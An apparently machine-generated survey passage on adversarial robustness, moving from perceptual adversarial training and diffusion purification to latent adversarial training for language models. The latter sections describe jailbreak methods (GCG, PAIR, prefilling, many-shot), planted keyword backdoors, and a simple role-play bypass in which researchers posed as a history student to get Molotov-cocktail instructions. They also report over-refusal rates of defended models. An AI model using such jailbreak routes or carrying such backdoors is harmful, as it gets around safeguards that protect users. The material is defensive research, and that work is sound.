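The projection step of PGD is trivial for an L∞ ball, but the set of images within a given LPIPS distance has no such simple shape. Laidlaw and colleagues built one attack, Perceptual PGD, that approximates both the step and the projection. Their stronger attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty for exceeding it. It searches for the image $\tilde x$ that maximizes

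$$\mathcal L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the classifier's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the correct one. The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows in proportion to the excess outside it. LPA begins with a weight λ of 0.01 and takes a series of gradient steps. If the image ends up outside the bound, the attack multiplies λ by 10 and goes on, for five rounds in all. If the image is still outside after that, a final projection brings it back.

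Running five rounds for every training image would be too slow, so PAT uses a faster variant, Fast-LPA, which makes a single run while λ rises from 1 to 10 and skips the final projection. Without that projection, the images sometimes exceed the bound, which would be unacceptable in a test but does no harm in training. PAT is otherwise ordinary adversarial training with Fast-LPA in place of PGD, and it takes only slightly longer.

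The defender also has to choose which network measures the distance. Externally bounded training uses a separate, fixed network such as AlexNet. In self-bounded training, the classifier measures distance with its own activations, so the allowed set shifts as the classifier learns. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS matched human judgments better than L2 distance did even when computed with an untrained network, so this measure may be useful even early in training, when the activations are close to random.

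### Checking the distance against human judgment

To test whether LPIPS works for adversarial images, they showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs consisting of a natural image and an attacked version of it. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and the worker then said whether the two were the same or different. The study covered seven attacks at three sizes each and collected about 14,000 annotations of 2,800 pairs. Workers called identical images "different" 4.1% of the time.

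The share of "different" answers for an attack correlated closely with its average LPIPS distance. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet, the best of the networks tested. Because both measures are averages, this doesn't establish that LPIPS matches human perception of any single image.

The study also explains how one bound could cover several kinds of attack. A recoloring that moves each of an image's 150,528 numbers by 15 on the 0-to-255 scale has an L2 length of about 5,800, nearly five times the study's medium L2 bound of 1,200. Training on an L2 ball large enough to include such recolorings would ruin the classifier. When Laidlaw and colleagues measured five types of adversarial image, the L2 and L∞ distances differed widely from type to type. The LPIPS distances were similar for attacks that people found about equally noticeable, so a moderate LPIPS bound could include all five.

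"About equally" overstates how similar the rates were. At the medium sizes used for testing, workers noticed 11% of L∞ changes, 12% of L2 changes, 17% of warps and 42% of recolorings.

### Results against five attacks

The main test used ImageNet-100 and five attacks that PAT had not trained on. The "all five" column gives the union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack. All figures are percentages.

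| Training | Clean | All five | Warping | Recoloring | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 81.7 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 12.3 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 0.5 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 32.5 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 75.7 | 25.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 1.6 |

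PAT's union accuracy of 32.5% is low, but it is more than double the 12.3% of L2 training. The gain comes only from warping and recoloring. Against warping, self-bounded PAT keeps 51.3% accuracy, compared with 22.8% for L2 training, and the gap on recoloring is smaller. Against L∞, L2 and JPEG changes, PAT does no better than L2 training. Pixel distances should be least reliable for warping and recoloring, because these attacks move pixels or shift colors across the whole image.

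Self-bounded PAT lowers clean accuracy by 16.5 points compared with ordinary training, but L2 training also lowers it by 13.8 points. AlexNet-bounded PAT is slightly more accurate than L2 training on clean images and has twice the union accuracy. However, a network trained on a single attack resists that attack better than PAT does. Networks trained only on JPEG, warping or recoloring attacks kept 74.8%, 65.3% and 69.3% accuracy against those attacks, respectively.

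On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues also compared PAT with training on all four of the attacks in that test. The best strategy for doing so, which updates the network on whichever attack gives the highest loss, had 21.4% union accuracy and 84.0% clean accuracy. Self-bounded PAT had 21.9% union accuracy and 82.4% clean accuracy without training on any of the four, and took a quarter of the time to train. AlexNet-bounded PAT raised union accuracy to 27.8%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%. Training on one randomly chosen attack at each step takes less compute than training on the worst of the four, but its union accuracy was 0.7%.

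Kaufmann and colleagues later found that perceptual training beat the Lp baselines on their benchmark. This is useful support for the view, since Laidlaw and colleagues had no part in choosing the benchmark's attacks.

### Failures inside and outside the threat model

The LPA results in the last column of the table are the hardest to reconcile with the argument. LPA searches the same set of changes that PAT is meant to defend against, and it reduces the best classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 2.4%. Workers noticed 27% of LPA's changes at this size, a higher share than for most of the other attacks, but saw no difference in the remaining 73%. So PAT made the classifier robust to a good share of the changes that five other attacks find, but not to all or nearly all of the changes a person would overlook.

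The same classifier kept at least 39.6% accuracy when LPA measured distance with the classifier's own activations, under a bound of comparable size. This test is easier because an attacker who can change the classifier's activations only slightly can't change its output much either. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal later raised accuracy under AlexNet-bounded LPA on CIFAR-10 from 9.8% to 30.8% by adding variation regularization, which penalizes how much the network's features change under attack.

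LPIPS can also be fooled, since it is computed by a neural network. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that adversarial perturbations work against both LPIPS and DreamSim, a newer perceptual distance. An attacker might therefore find changes that people overlook but LPIPS scores as large, and PAT would never have trained on them. The paper's remedy is to compute the distance with an adversarially trained network. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) similarly takes a lower LPIPS score as evidence of less measured distortion, not as proof that people can't see the change.

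Laidlaw and colleagues explicitly exclude visible attacks, such as adversarial patches, from their threat model. An adversarial patch is a conspicuous, sticker-like area that makes a classifier ignore the rest of the picture. A person sees the patch but still names the object correctly. Researchers continue to treat patches as a separate problem. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), for instance, trains detectors on one patch and tests them on patches they haven't seen.

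### Whether the test attacks were unforeseen

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, object to the word "unforeseen" because the LPIPS attack is the strongest in the experiments and its threat model contains a large portion of the others. Let S be the set of changes the defender trains on and T the set the attacker uses. Under their definition, the adversary is foreseen if T lies inside S, whatever the attack is called, and unforeseen only if T contains all of S and more.

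Defenders of PAT can reply that finding a set which contains the attacks is the whole aim. Someone who has never heard of recoloring attacks but trains on a set that happens to include them has solved the practical problem. Dai and colleagues' own framework supports this reply. If T lies inside S, the worst-case loss over T can't exceed the worst-case loss over S:

$$T\subseteq S\;\Rightarrow\; L_T(f)\le L_S(f).$$

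A small loss over the perceptual set would therefore guarantee robustness to every attack in the set, but PAT's loss there is not small. Its 2.4% accuracy under LPA guarantees almost nothing about the other attacks, even if the set contains all of them. The 32.5% was measured on five particular attacks, and accuracy under a sixth from the same set could be much lower.

The evidence that the perceptual set contains the test attacks is also weaker than it looks. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly every image vulnerable to an L2 or warping attack was also vulnerable to LPA, but this shows that the vulnerable images overlap, not that the changes do. When they measured the changes on CIFAR-10, the test attacks had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, slightly beyond the training bound of 1. For self-bounded PAT, the average was 0.88, well beyond the bound of 0.5, although the training attack,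 Fast-LPA, also exceeds its bound because it has no projection step. Adding one cut union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%.

The size of the bound matters as much as the choice of distance. The table combines CIFAR-10 results from both groups, and the row for a bound of 0.5 comes from Dai and colleagues. PAT measures distance with AlexNet throughout.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Warping | All four attacks |
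|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| PAT, bound 0.5 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| PAT, bound 0.7 | 80.0 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 33.2 | 16.7 |
| PAT, bound 1.0 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 27.8 |

With a bound of 0.5, PAT is no better than L2 training. It gains an advantage only as the bound approaches the distance of the test attacks, and accuracy on clean images and under L∞ and L2 attacks falls as the bound grows. The size of the training bound also explains a result that surprised Laidlaw and colleagues. Against warping attacks, PAT reached 64.5% accuracy, while a model trained specifically on warping reached 53.9%. When they doubled the warping model's training bound, its accuracy rose to 76.1%.

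This favors Dai and colleagues' interpretation that PAT protects against attacks its training set covers or nearly covers. PAT is still a nontrivial defense, since no practical L2 ball would cover the same attacks. But a defender has to choose the right size for the bound as well as the right distance measure. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues set the two PAT bounds after comparing how far the test attacks moved images under each network's distance. A defender facing an unknown attack can't make that comparison and would have to rely on studies of what people notice.

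### Cleaning the image before classifying it

Purification also aims to defend against a broad range of attacks, but without using a distance between images. A generative model trained on natural images first cleans the input, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The basic method doesn't train on attacks, so in principle it has no particular attack to overfit.

DiffPure (2022) is the usual reference point. It adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which generates images by taking noise away step by step. This is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation along with the noise. More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys image details, and *DiffAttack* (2023) found that clean accuracy falls as the amount of noise grows.

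DiffPure's first published result on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 42.2% accuracy under a stronger attack with the usual L∞ bound of 8/255. *ADBM* (2024) explains why the early tests were too weak. An attacker needs the gradient through the whole purifier, which runs the diffusion model dozens of times, and computing that gradient exactly took too much memory. The stronger attack saves memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. It also averages the gradient over many runs, because the purifier's random noise makes any single gradient unreliable.

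Randomness may account for much of the robustness that remains. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested what happens when the attacker knows the random numbers the purifier will use, and concluded that these purifiers evade the attack by chance and cannot remove the perturbation. Consistent with this, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation.

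More recent purifiers do better. AMRM-Pure, from Dou and colleagues, uses a model that hides patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. Adversarial perturbations make this reconstruction much worse, even when the perturbations are invisible to a person. The purifier therefore changes the image in small steps to lower the reconstruction error, much like PGD in reverse. The best version also includes fine-tuning on L∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10 it classifies 93.1% of clean images correctly and 62.1% under the strong L∞ attack. Its accuracy is 65.1% against L1 attacks and 73.6% against L2 attacks, neither of which were included in the fine-tuning.

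AMRM-Pure scores higher on the unseen attacks than on the attack used for fine-tuning, probably because the L1 and L2 attacks at these sizes are weaker. DiffPure, which has no such fine-tuning, shows the same ordering (44.3% for L1, 60.8% for L2 and 42.2% for L∞). AMRM-Pure still improves on DiffPure by 13 to 21 points on all three attacks. But all three are bounded by pixel norms, so the results don't measure robustness to warping or recoloring, where PAT made its gains.

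Under AutoAttack the same purifier scores 75.8%, almost 14 points above the 62.1% it scores under the stronger attack. Dou and colleagues use the AutoAttack figure to compare it with adversarially trained networks, the best of which scores 63.4%. AutoAttack is known to overstate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, so the fairer comparison is between 62.1% and 63.4%, which is roughly a tie. The purifier is also slow, taking 62.5 seconds on one GPU to process a batch of 32 ImageNet pictures, or about two seconds each. On ImageNet, with an L∞ bound of 4/255, its robust accuracy is 36.9%.

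*PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness, so the attacker can know exactly what the purifier will do. It averages 66.23% across L∞, L1 and L2 attacks, but its tests only approximate the purifier's gradient, using BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities* found that BPDA's usual shortcut, treating the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, works for simple filters but works poorly for diffusion purifiers. An attack with exact gradients might find more failures.

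### One model for many attack sizes

PAT works only with a large enough bound, but a large bound lowers clean accuracy, so a defender would like to avoid fixing the size in advance. Hou and Liu address this for L∞ attacks with a network that uses the expected attack size to compute factors that rescale and shift its internal features. All sizes share the remaining weights. On CIFAR-10, the network averages 74.7% accuracy over five sizes from 0 to 8/255, compared with 71.2% for an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen sizes. At 7/255, a size absent from training, their network scores 51.4%, compared with 48.7% for a network trained at 8/255.

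These figures assume that the network is set to the approximate strength of the attack, which an attacker won't disclose. Fixing the setting at 8/255 keeps most of the benefit, with an average of 73.1%, but lowers clean accuracy from 93.9% to 87.4%. The method also covers only different sizes of one kind of attack.

Hou and Liu also tested the approach on text, using a news-topic classifier and an attacker who replaces words with others that have similar embeddings. At the loosest similarity limit, the classifier kept 19.8% accuracy, compared with 23.3% for a model trained at that limit. The limit applies only to word swaps, and text has no general distance measure that tracks human judgment as well as LPIPS does for images.

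More training data is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that robustness improves only logarithmically with the amount of data. Careful data selection and larger models matter more than the training method.

### Whether robust classifiers see categories as people do

PAT relies on neural networks being similar enough to human vision to stand in for it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested the related idea that robust classifiers categorize images as people do. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two classifiers confidently labeled differently, such as one as a lion and the other as a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to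 choose between the two labels.

Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, which is no better than guessing. The majority vote of other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The four classifiers' scores had to average 50%, because a person's choice always matched exactly one of the two classifiers being compared. But an individual classifier could have scored much higher. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues found that a classifier with human-like categories would have scored at least 85%.

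Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy agreed with people no more often than the rest.

Many of these pictures are far from any natural photograph, and adversarial training constrains a classifier only near its training images. The classifiers can therefore be as robust as claimed inside their L∞ ball and still label images outside it differently than people do. Reznik and colleagues tested only models built for L∞ changes of 4/255, so it is still unknown whether perceptual training would bring a classifier's categories closer to human ones.

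## The view that training hidden layers reaches failures nobody has found

Perceptual adversarial training changes the image and uses hidden activations to measure how far the image has moved. Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the activations themselves. Its supporters argue that attacking the activations can trigger a failure without finding the input that causes it. This would be especially useful for language models, since nobody can list every prompt users will try. In published tests, LAT often helps against jailbreaks the defender did not train on, but the benefit varies greatly by jailbreak.

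### Origins in image classifiers and alignment research

Layerwise adversarial training began mainly as a way to make image classifiers more accurate. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017) perturbed the activations throughout a network during training. To save computation, they stored the sign of the loss gradient at each perturbed layer from one batch of images and added a small multiple of it to that layer's activations for the next batch. Images in the two batches mostly belonged to different classes, so the perturbation tended to push an image's activations toward a wrong class. This training raised an AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet from 56.1% to 59.2%.

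The layerwise network also became more robust, although it had never trained on an adversarial image. It kept 68.4% accuracy under the largest fast gradient sign attack in the CIFAR-10 comparison, while an ordinary network kept 34.7%. A network trained on perturbed images did better against this attack, at 77.1%, but had lower accuracy on clean images (88.7%, compared with 91.2% for the layerwise network).

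Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "latent adversarial training" in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. They attacked the hidden layers of classifiers that had already been through Mądry-style training and found the classifiers less robust there than at the input. They then fine-tuned the networks on adversarial images and adversarial activations together. After two epochs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 53.8%, compared with 47.1% for a network fine-tuned for the same number of epochs on adversarial images alone. Random noise in the hidden layer gave no gain (47.0%), so the direction of the perturbation mattered. Both groups measured robustness only to small, norm-bounded pixel changes, so neither tested unforeseen attacks.

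AI alignment researchers came to a similar idea from a different problem. In 2019 Paul Christiano considered how to train a model that never behaves unacceptably, even on rare inputs. An adversary could search for inputs that cause bad behavior, but it may be unable to construct some of them. For example, a model might misbehave only when it reads an order with a valid digital signature that nobody in the laboratory can forge. Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to describe such an input. Evan Hubinger developed this proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which concerns models that do well in training but behave unacceptably on some input after deployment.

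Perturbing hidden states is one way to relax the adversary's task. The adversary sets the activations that a signed order would cause, without forging the signature. Casper and colleagues credit posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for insights about the method.

### The objective and the argument for it

Divide a network into lower layers f, which turn an input x into a hidden state, and upper layers g, which turn the hidden state into an output. Ordinary adversarial training solves

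$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal L\big(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big),$$

while LAT solves

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The two objectives differ only in where the adversary adds δ. In LAT, the lower layers process the original input, and PGD searches for the worst perturbation of the hidden state rather than of the input.

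Backdoors show why this might help. Suppose a model writes nonsense whenever a prompt contains one rare keyword. A defender who searches over prompts has to guess the keyword. But the lower layers must register the keyword, and the upper layers must respond to it. If the keyword shifts the hidden state in a particular direction, gradient steps on the hidden state of an ordinary prompt might find that direction. Training can then teach the upper layers not to respond to that shift.

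Casper and colleagues expect this to work because hidden layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than inputs do. They use perturbations of the hidden states as a substitute for inputs that the developers failed to anticipate, and don't assume that a real attacker can access those states.

### Held-out attacks on images and text

Casper and colleagues tested LAT on image classification, text classification and text generation. For each task, they planted backdoors in a model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with ordinary adversarial training, LAT or random hidden-layer perturbations. They tried many perturbation sizes and saved the model at several points in each run. This gave each method a range of trade-offs between clean performance and robustness, and they compared the methods by the area under the curve of the best trade-offs.

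The image experiment used a ResNet-50, one epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet, and 18 held-out attacks from the ImageNet-UA collection. LAT perturbed the activations just before the network's final pooling step. It increased the area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, so if ordinary training had added 1 unit, LAT would have added 1.68. Every point on the best trade-off curve came from a LAT model. The gain was also 68% greater for backdoors triggered by a patch pasted onto the image, but only 1.5% greater for those triggered by natural features of the photograph.

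Ordinary Lp training often reduced the network's robustness to the held-out attacks. This appears to conflict with the ImageNet-UA results, in which L∞ training raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy under unforeseen attacks from 1.6% to 10.0%. Casper and colleagues say the findings are compatible. Some of their own adversarially trained models improved, but most checkpoints from most runs got worse.

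That answer doesn't explain why harm was so common in their experiment. One epoch of fine-tuning gives an ordinary network little time to adapt, which may be part of the reason. They also used more attacks than the eight in the benchmark's main score. The 68% figure compares LAT with brief adversarial fine-tuning, and a network with full adversarial training might be a stronger competitor.

The advantage almost disappeared in text classification, where DeBERTa-v3-large had to recognize passages that describe someone being injured. Ordinary adversarial training perturbed the token embeddings, and LAT perturbed the third of 24 hidden layers. LAT's gain in area was 1.1% greater on adversarial passages written by people and 1.0% greater on backdoors. The two methods may have performed similarly because embeddings are themselves an internal representation and the third layer is close to them.

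For text generation, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, along with eight keyword backdoors. They then trained it on desirable text alone, with perturbations, and measured how well it forgot the rest. The results depended on the dataset:

- On BeaverTails, LAT was better at making the model forget harmful text, but ordinary adversarial training was better at removing the backdoors.
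- On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the methods were about equal on undesirable text, and LAT was better at removing the same backdoors.

Each kind of training strengthened a backdoor under some settings. The experiments did not test jailbreaks, so they gave no direct evidence that LAT makes a chatbot harder to jailbreak.

### Targeted attacks on hidden layers

Several of the same researchers took up jailbreaks next. The adversary in the earlier experiments was untargeted, meaning that it pushed the model away from the correct output in whatever direction raised the loss. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead used an adversary that tries to produce a specific harmful reply ỹ:

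$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathcal L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

The defender trains the model to refuse despite this perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the positions of the user's prompt, at four layers, each with its own L2 bound. They also trained on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

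The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. "Refusal training" uses harmful requests with no perturbations, and the method in the last column adds attacks on both the embeddings and the hidden layers.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
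| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The first six rows give the attacks' success rates. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a request until it succeeds. Prefilling starts the model's reply with the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. AutoPrompt and GCG use gradients to search for tokens that make the model comply. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

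The model trained with perturbations resisted all five jailbreaks better than the one with refusal training alone, but scored 2.6 points lower on MMLU. However, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the hidden-layer attacks and how much from the embedding attacks. In a similar experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat, which included a model trained with embedding attacks alone, Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding hidden-layer attacks gave the best average robustness. The combined method also matched or beat R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, on all but one measure, with more than 700 times fewer passes through the model.

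The trained Llama-3 model still had simple weaknesses. Sheshadri and colleagues got past its refusals without any optimization, by posing as a student of twentieth-century history who wanted to know about Molotov cocktails and how people make them.

Their backdoor experiments test the original argument more directly, because the defender did not know the trigger. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train five language models in which a secret keyword unlocked harmful answers. DPO teaches a model to prefer one reply over another. A separate reward model gave safer replies higher scores.

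| Keyword | Before, with keyword | DPO, with keyword | DPO and LAT, with keyword | DPO and LAT, without keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

LAT greatly weakened both backdoors even though neither keyword appeared in training. This is good evidence that a hidden-layer attack can reach a failure without the input that causes it. Both models still scored lower with the keyword than without it, so LAT did not remove the failure completely. The defender also had a rough idea of what the bad behavior would look like and used examples of harmful text to guide the adversary, which would not be possible for a failure nobody had imagined.

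Sheshadri and colleagues also hoped that LAT would remove harmful abilities where ordinary fine-tuning only suppresses them. They tested this on models trained to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Retraining on just two examples, for up to 20 steps, recovered an average of 59.9% of the lost performance in the LAT models and 74.7% in the models trained without LAT. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it remained.

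### Attacks on the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues train against the continuous attacks described earlier, which perturb only the token embeddings. Each attack takes ten gradient steps and keeps the perturbation's L2 norm within a fraction of the average embedding's length. One version of their method, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness. The other, CAPO, leaves these out and uses a loss that keeps the model close to its original behavior.

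They tested the models on 40 harmful requests, using jailbreaks made of real text. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 85 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0 | 65 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 | 90 |
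| Mistral-7B | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 0 | 100 |

AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the in-context attack first shows the model 64 examples of compliance. CAT protected Mistral-7B well against three of the attacks but only reduced PAIR's successes from 36 to 31 of the 40 requests. On Phi-3-mini, CAT gave no protection against PAIR, yet the model refused 14 of the 40 harmless requests, which were for things like a story or instructions for baking a chocolate cake. CAPO did much better on the same model, so the choice of loss matters as well as the perturbation.

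The perturbation is still necessary. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained a Gemma model with the CAPO loss but no attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. When they included attacks, it fell by 52.5 points, from 70% to 17.5%. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed the correlation from only four models, and GCG is itself a gradient-based attack, so the correlation is weak evidence about attacks like PAIR.

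Standard tests can hide a loss of helpfulness. MMLU questions normally lack the formatting that marks a conversation with a chatbot, and robust models may refuse only when that formatting is present. Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions with the formatting included. The original Zephyr-7B refused none of them, their robust version refused 217, and R2D2 refused 308.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still fail against attacks as simple as translating a request or putting it in the past tense. To address this, they add generated prompts to continuous training.

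### Removing the refusal signal

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration*, use a perturbation that requires no gradient search. They compare a model's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests, and take the average difference D as the signal that leads the model to refuse. They keep only the dimensions in which this difference is most consistent, marked by a mask M, and subtract the result from the hidden state H:

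$$\hat H = H-\lambda\,M\odot D.$$

Here λ sets the strength, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The altered state causes the later layers to process a harmful request as harmless, and Yi and colleagues train the model to refuse the request anyway.

This training also makes models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the method adds a calibration step when the model is in use. A linear classifier at each layer screens for such requests and shifts their hidden states toward those of plainly harmless ones. The table gives results, in percent, for Llama-3-8B on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The random-search attack combines a prompt template with a search over tokens.

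| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Random search | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 62.4 | 91.8 | 10.0 |
| Untargeted LAT | 2.5 | 39.0 | 85.5 | 37.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 0.0 | 11.3 | 12.9 | 44.6 |
| Calibrated variant | 0.6 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 26.2 |

Two other sets of jailbreak prompts, human-written or machine-generated, had no success against the calibrated variant. Random search succeeded 13.8% of the time against this variant, compared with 67.9% without calibration. This drop is odd because calibration is supposed to make the model less cautious. On Mistral-7B, calibration instead raised the attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%.

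A defense can also look strong or weak against the same jailbreak depending on the harmful requests used in the test. When Yi and colleagues ran the random-search attack on the same Llama model with requests from another collection, AdvBench, it succeeded 63.0% of the time. For targeted LAT the rate was 67.0%, compared with 12.9% on HarmBench. Results on Qwen2-7B were weaker still, with PAIR's success falling only from 84.2% to 73.6%.

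Calibration reduces over-refusal, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Yi and colleagues report an over-refusal rate of 52.3% without calibration, and with it they report 26.2% in one comparison and 36.2% in another. They trained the calibrator on prompts from OR-Bench, which also supplied the test prompts, so it might do less well on other kinds of harmless requests.

### How representation rerouting differs

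Representation rerouting, the mechanism behind the circuit breakers of Zou and colleagues, doesn't train on attacks, either in the prompt or in the hidden layers. LAT uses an adversary to disturb the hidden state and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Rerouting turns the hidden states for harmful text away from their original direction, so the later layers lack the signal they need to continue that text. The defender doesn't have to choose a perturbation size, but still has to choose the layers and the examples of harm. A rerouted model also tends to give repetitive or meaningless replies where a LAT model would refuse. It did this so often in response to jailbreaks that Yi and colleagues left out its attack success rates, but its over-refusal rate of 13.3% was the lowest among the defenses they compared.

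### What a ball around a hidden state covers

Many of the hidden states that LAT trains on could never arise from a real prompt or image. Casper and colleagues point out that a layer's possible inputs don't generally produce every possible output. They regard training on unreachable states as an advantage, since it lets the adversary go beyond the failures that known inputs produce.

In principle, the extra states don't harm robustness. Let R(x) be the set of all hidden states that attacks on an input x can produce, and let B be the ball used in training. If B contains R(x), then a low loss throughout B protects against every attack on x, by the same argument that Dai and colleagues made for image changes.

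The extra states may make the model less helpful, however, because a model that learns to refuse throughout a large region may also refuse harmless requests within it. Yi and colleagues saw a related effect when they plotted hidden states before and after adversarial training. Before training, harmless requests that sounded dangerous were close to other harmless requests, but training moved them toward the harmful ones.

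A more serious problem is that B may not contain R(x). Kumari and colleagues use a bound that helps explain why. If the lower layers can stretch a small change by a factor of at most $L_f$ and the upper layers by at most $L_g$, the whole network can stretch it by at most $L_f L_g$. LAT tests only how the upper layers respond to a shift of limited size. If the lower layers can stretch a change twentyfold, an input change of length 0.5 could move the hidden state by 10, well outside a training ball of radius 5. A jailbreak that rewrites the whole request as code is even less likely to stay near the original hidden state.

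The defender can enlarge the ball or move it to another layer, but there is no theory for choosing the layer or size. Kumari and colleagues got their best results at layer 11 for CIFAR-10, layer 7 for CIFAR-100 and layer 2 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Casper and colleagues perturbed a late layer in their image classifier and early layers in their language models, while Sheshadri and colleagues chose four layers spread through the network.

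Choosing among these options requires some measure of success, which can make the design depend on known attacks. Kumari and colleagues set the size of the ball by how far known adversarial images moved the activations. Casper and colleagues chose layers for high clean and robust performance. If that included performance on the held-out attacks, those attacks influenced the defense even though the model never trained on them.

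A ball around a hidden state is therefore a threat model too. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa described it similarly, as an "uncertainty set" of activations. The defender has replaced an assumption about how attackers change inputs with one about how their attacks change activations. The new assumption is harder to check because nobody can look at a hidden state and judge whether a prompt could produce it.

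In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give evidence that the choice matters. They retrained three models with targeted LAT and tested them on seven jailbreaks. The table shows scores for three of the jailbreaks before and after training. These scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much harmful help the model gives. The table also shows over-refusal, as a percentage.

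| Model | GCG | Multilingual | CodeChameleon | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.9 → 6.9 | 15.8 → 6.4 | 23.3 → 19.9 | 5.6 → 21.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.8 → 4.5 | 10.0 → 4.2 | 22.3 → 19.2 | 10.0 → 38.4 |
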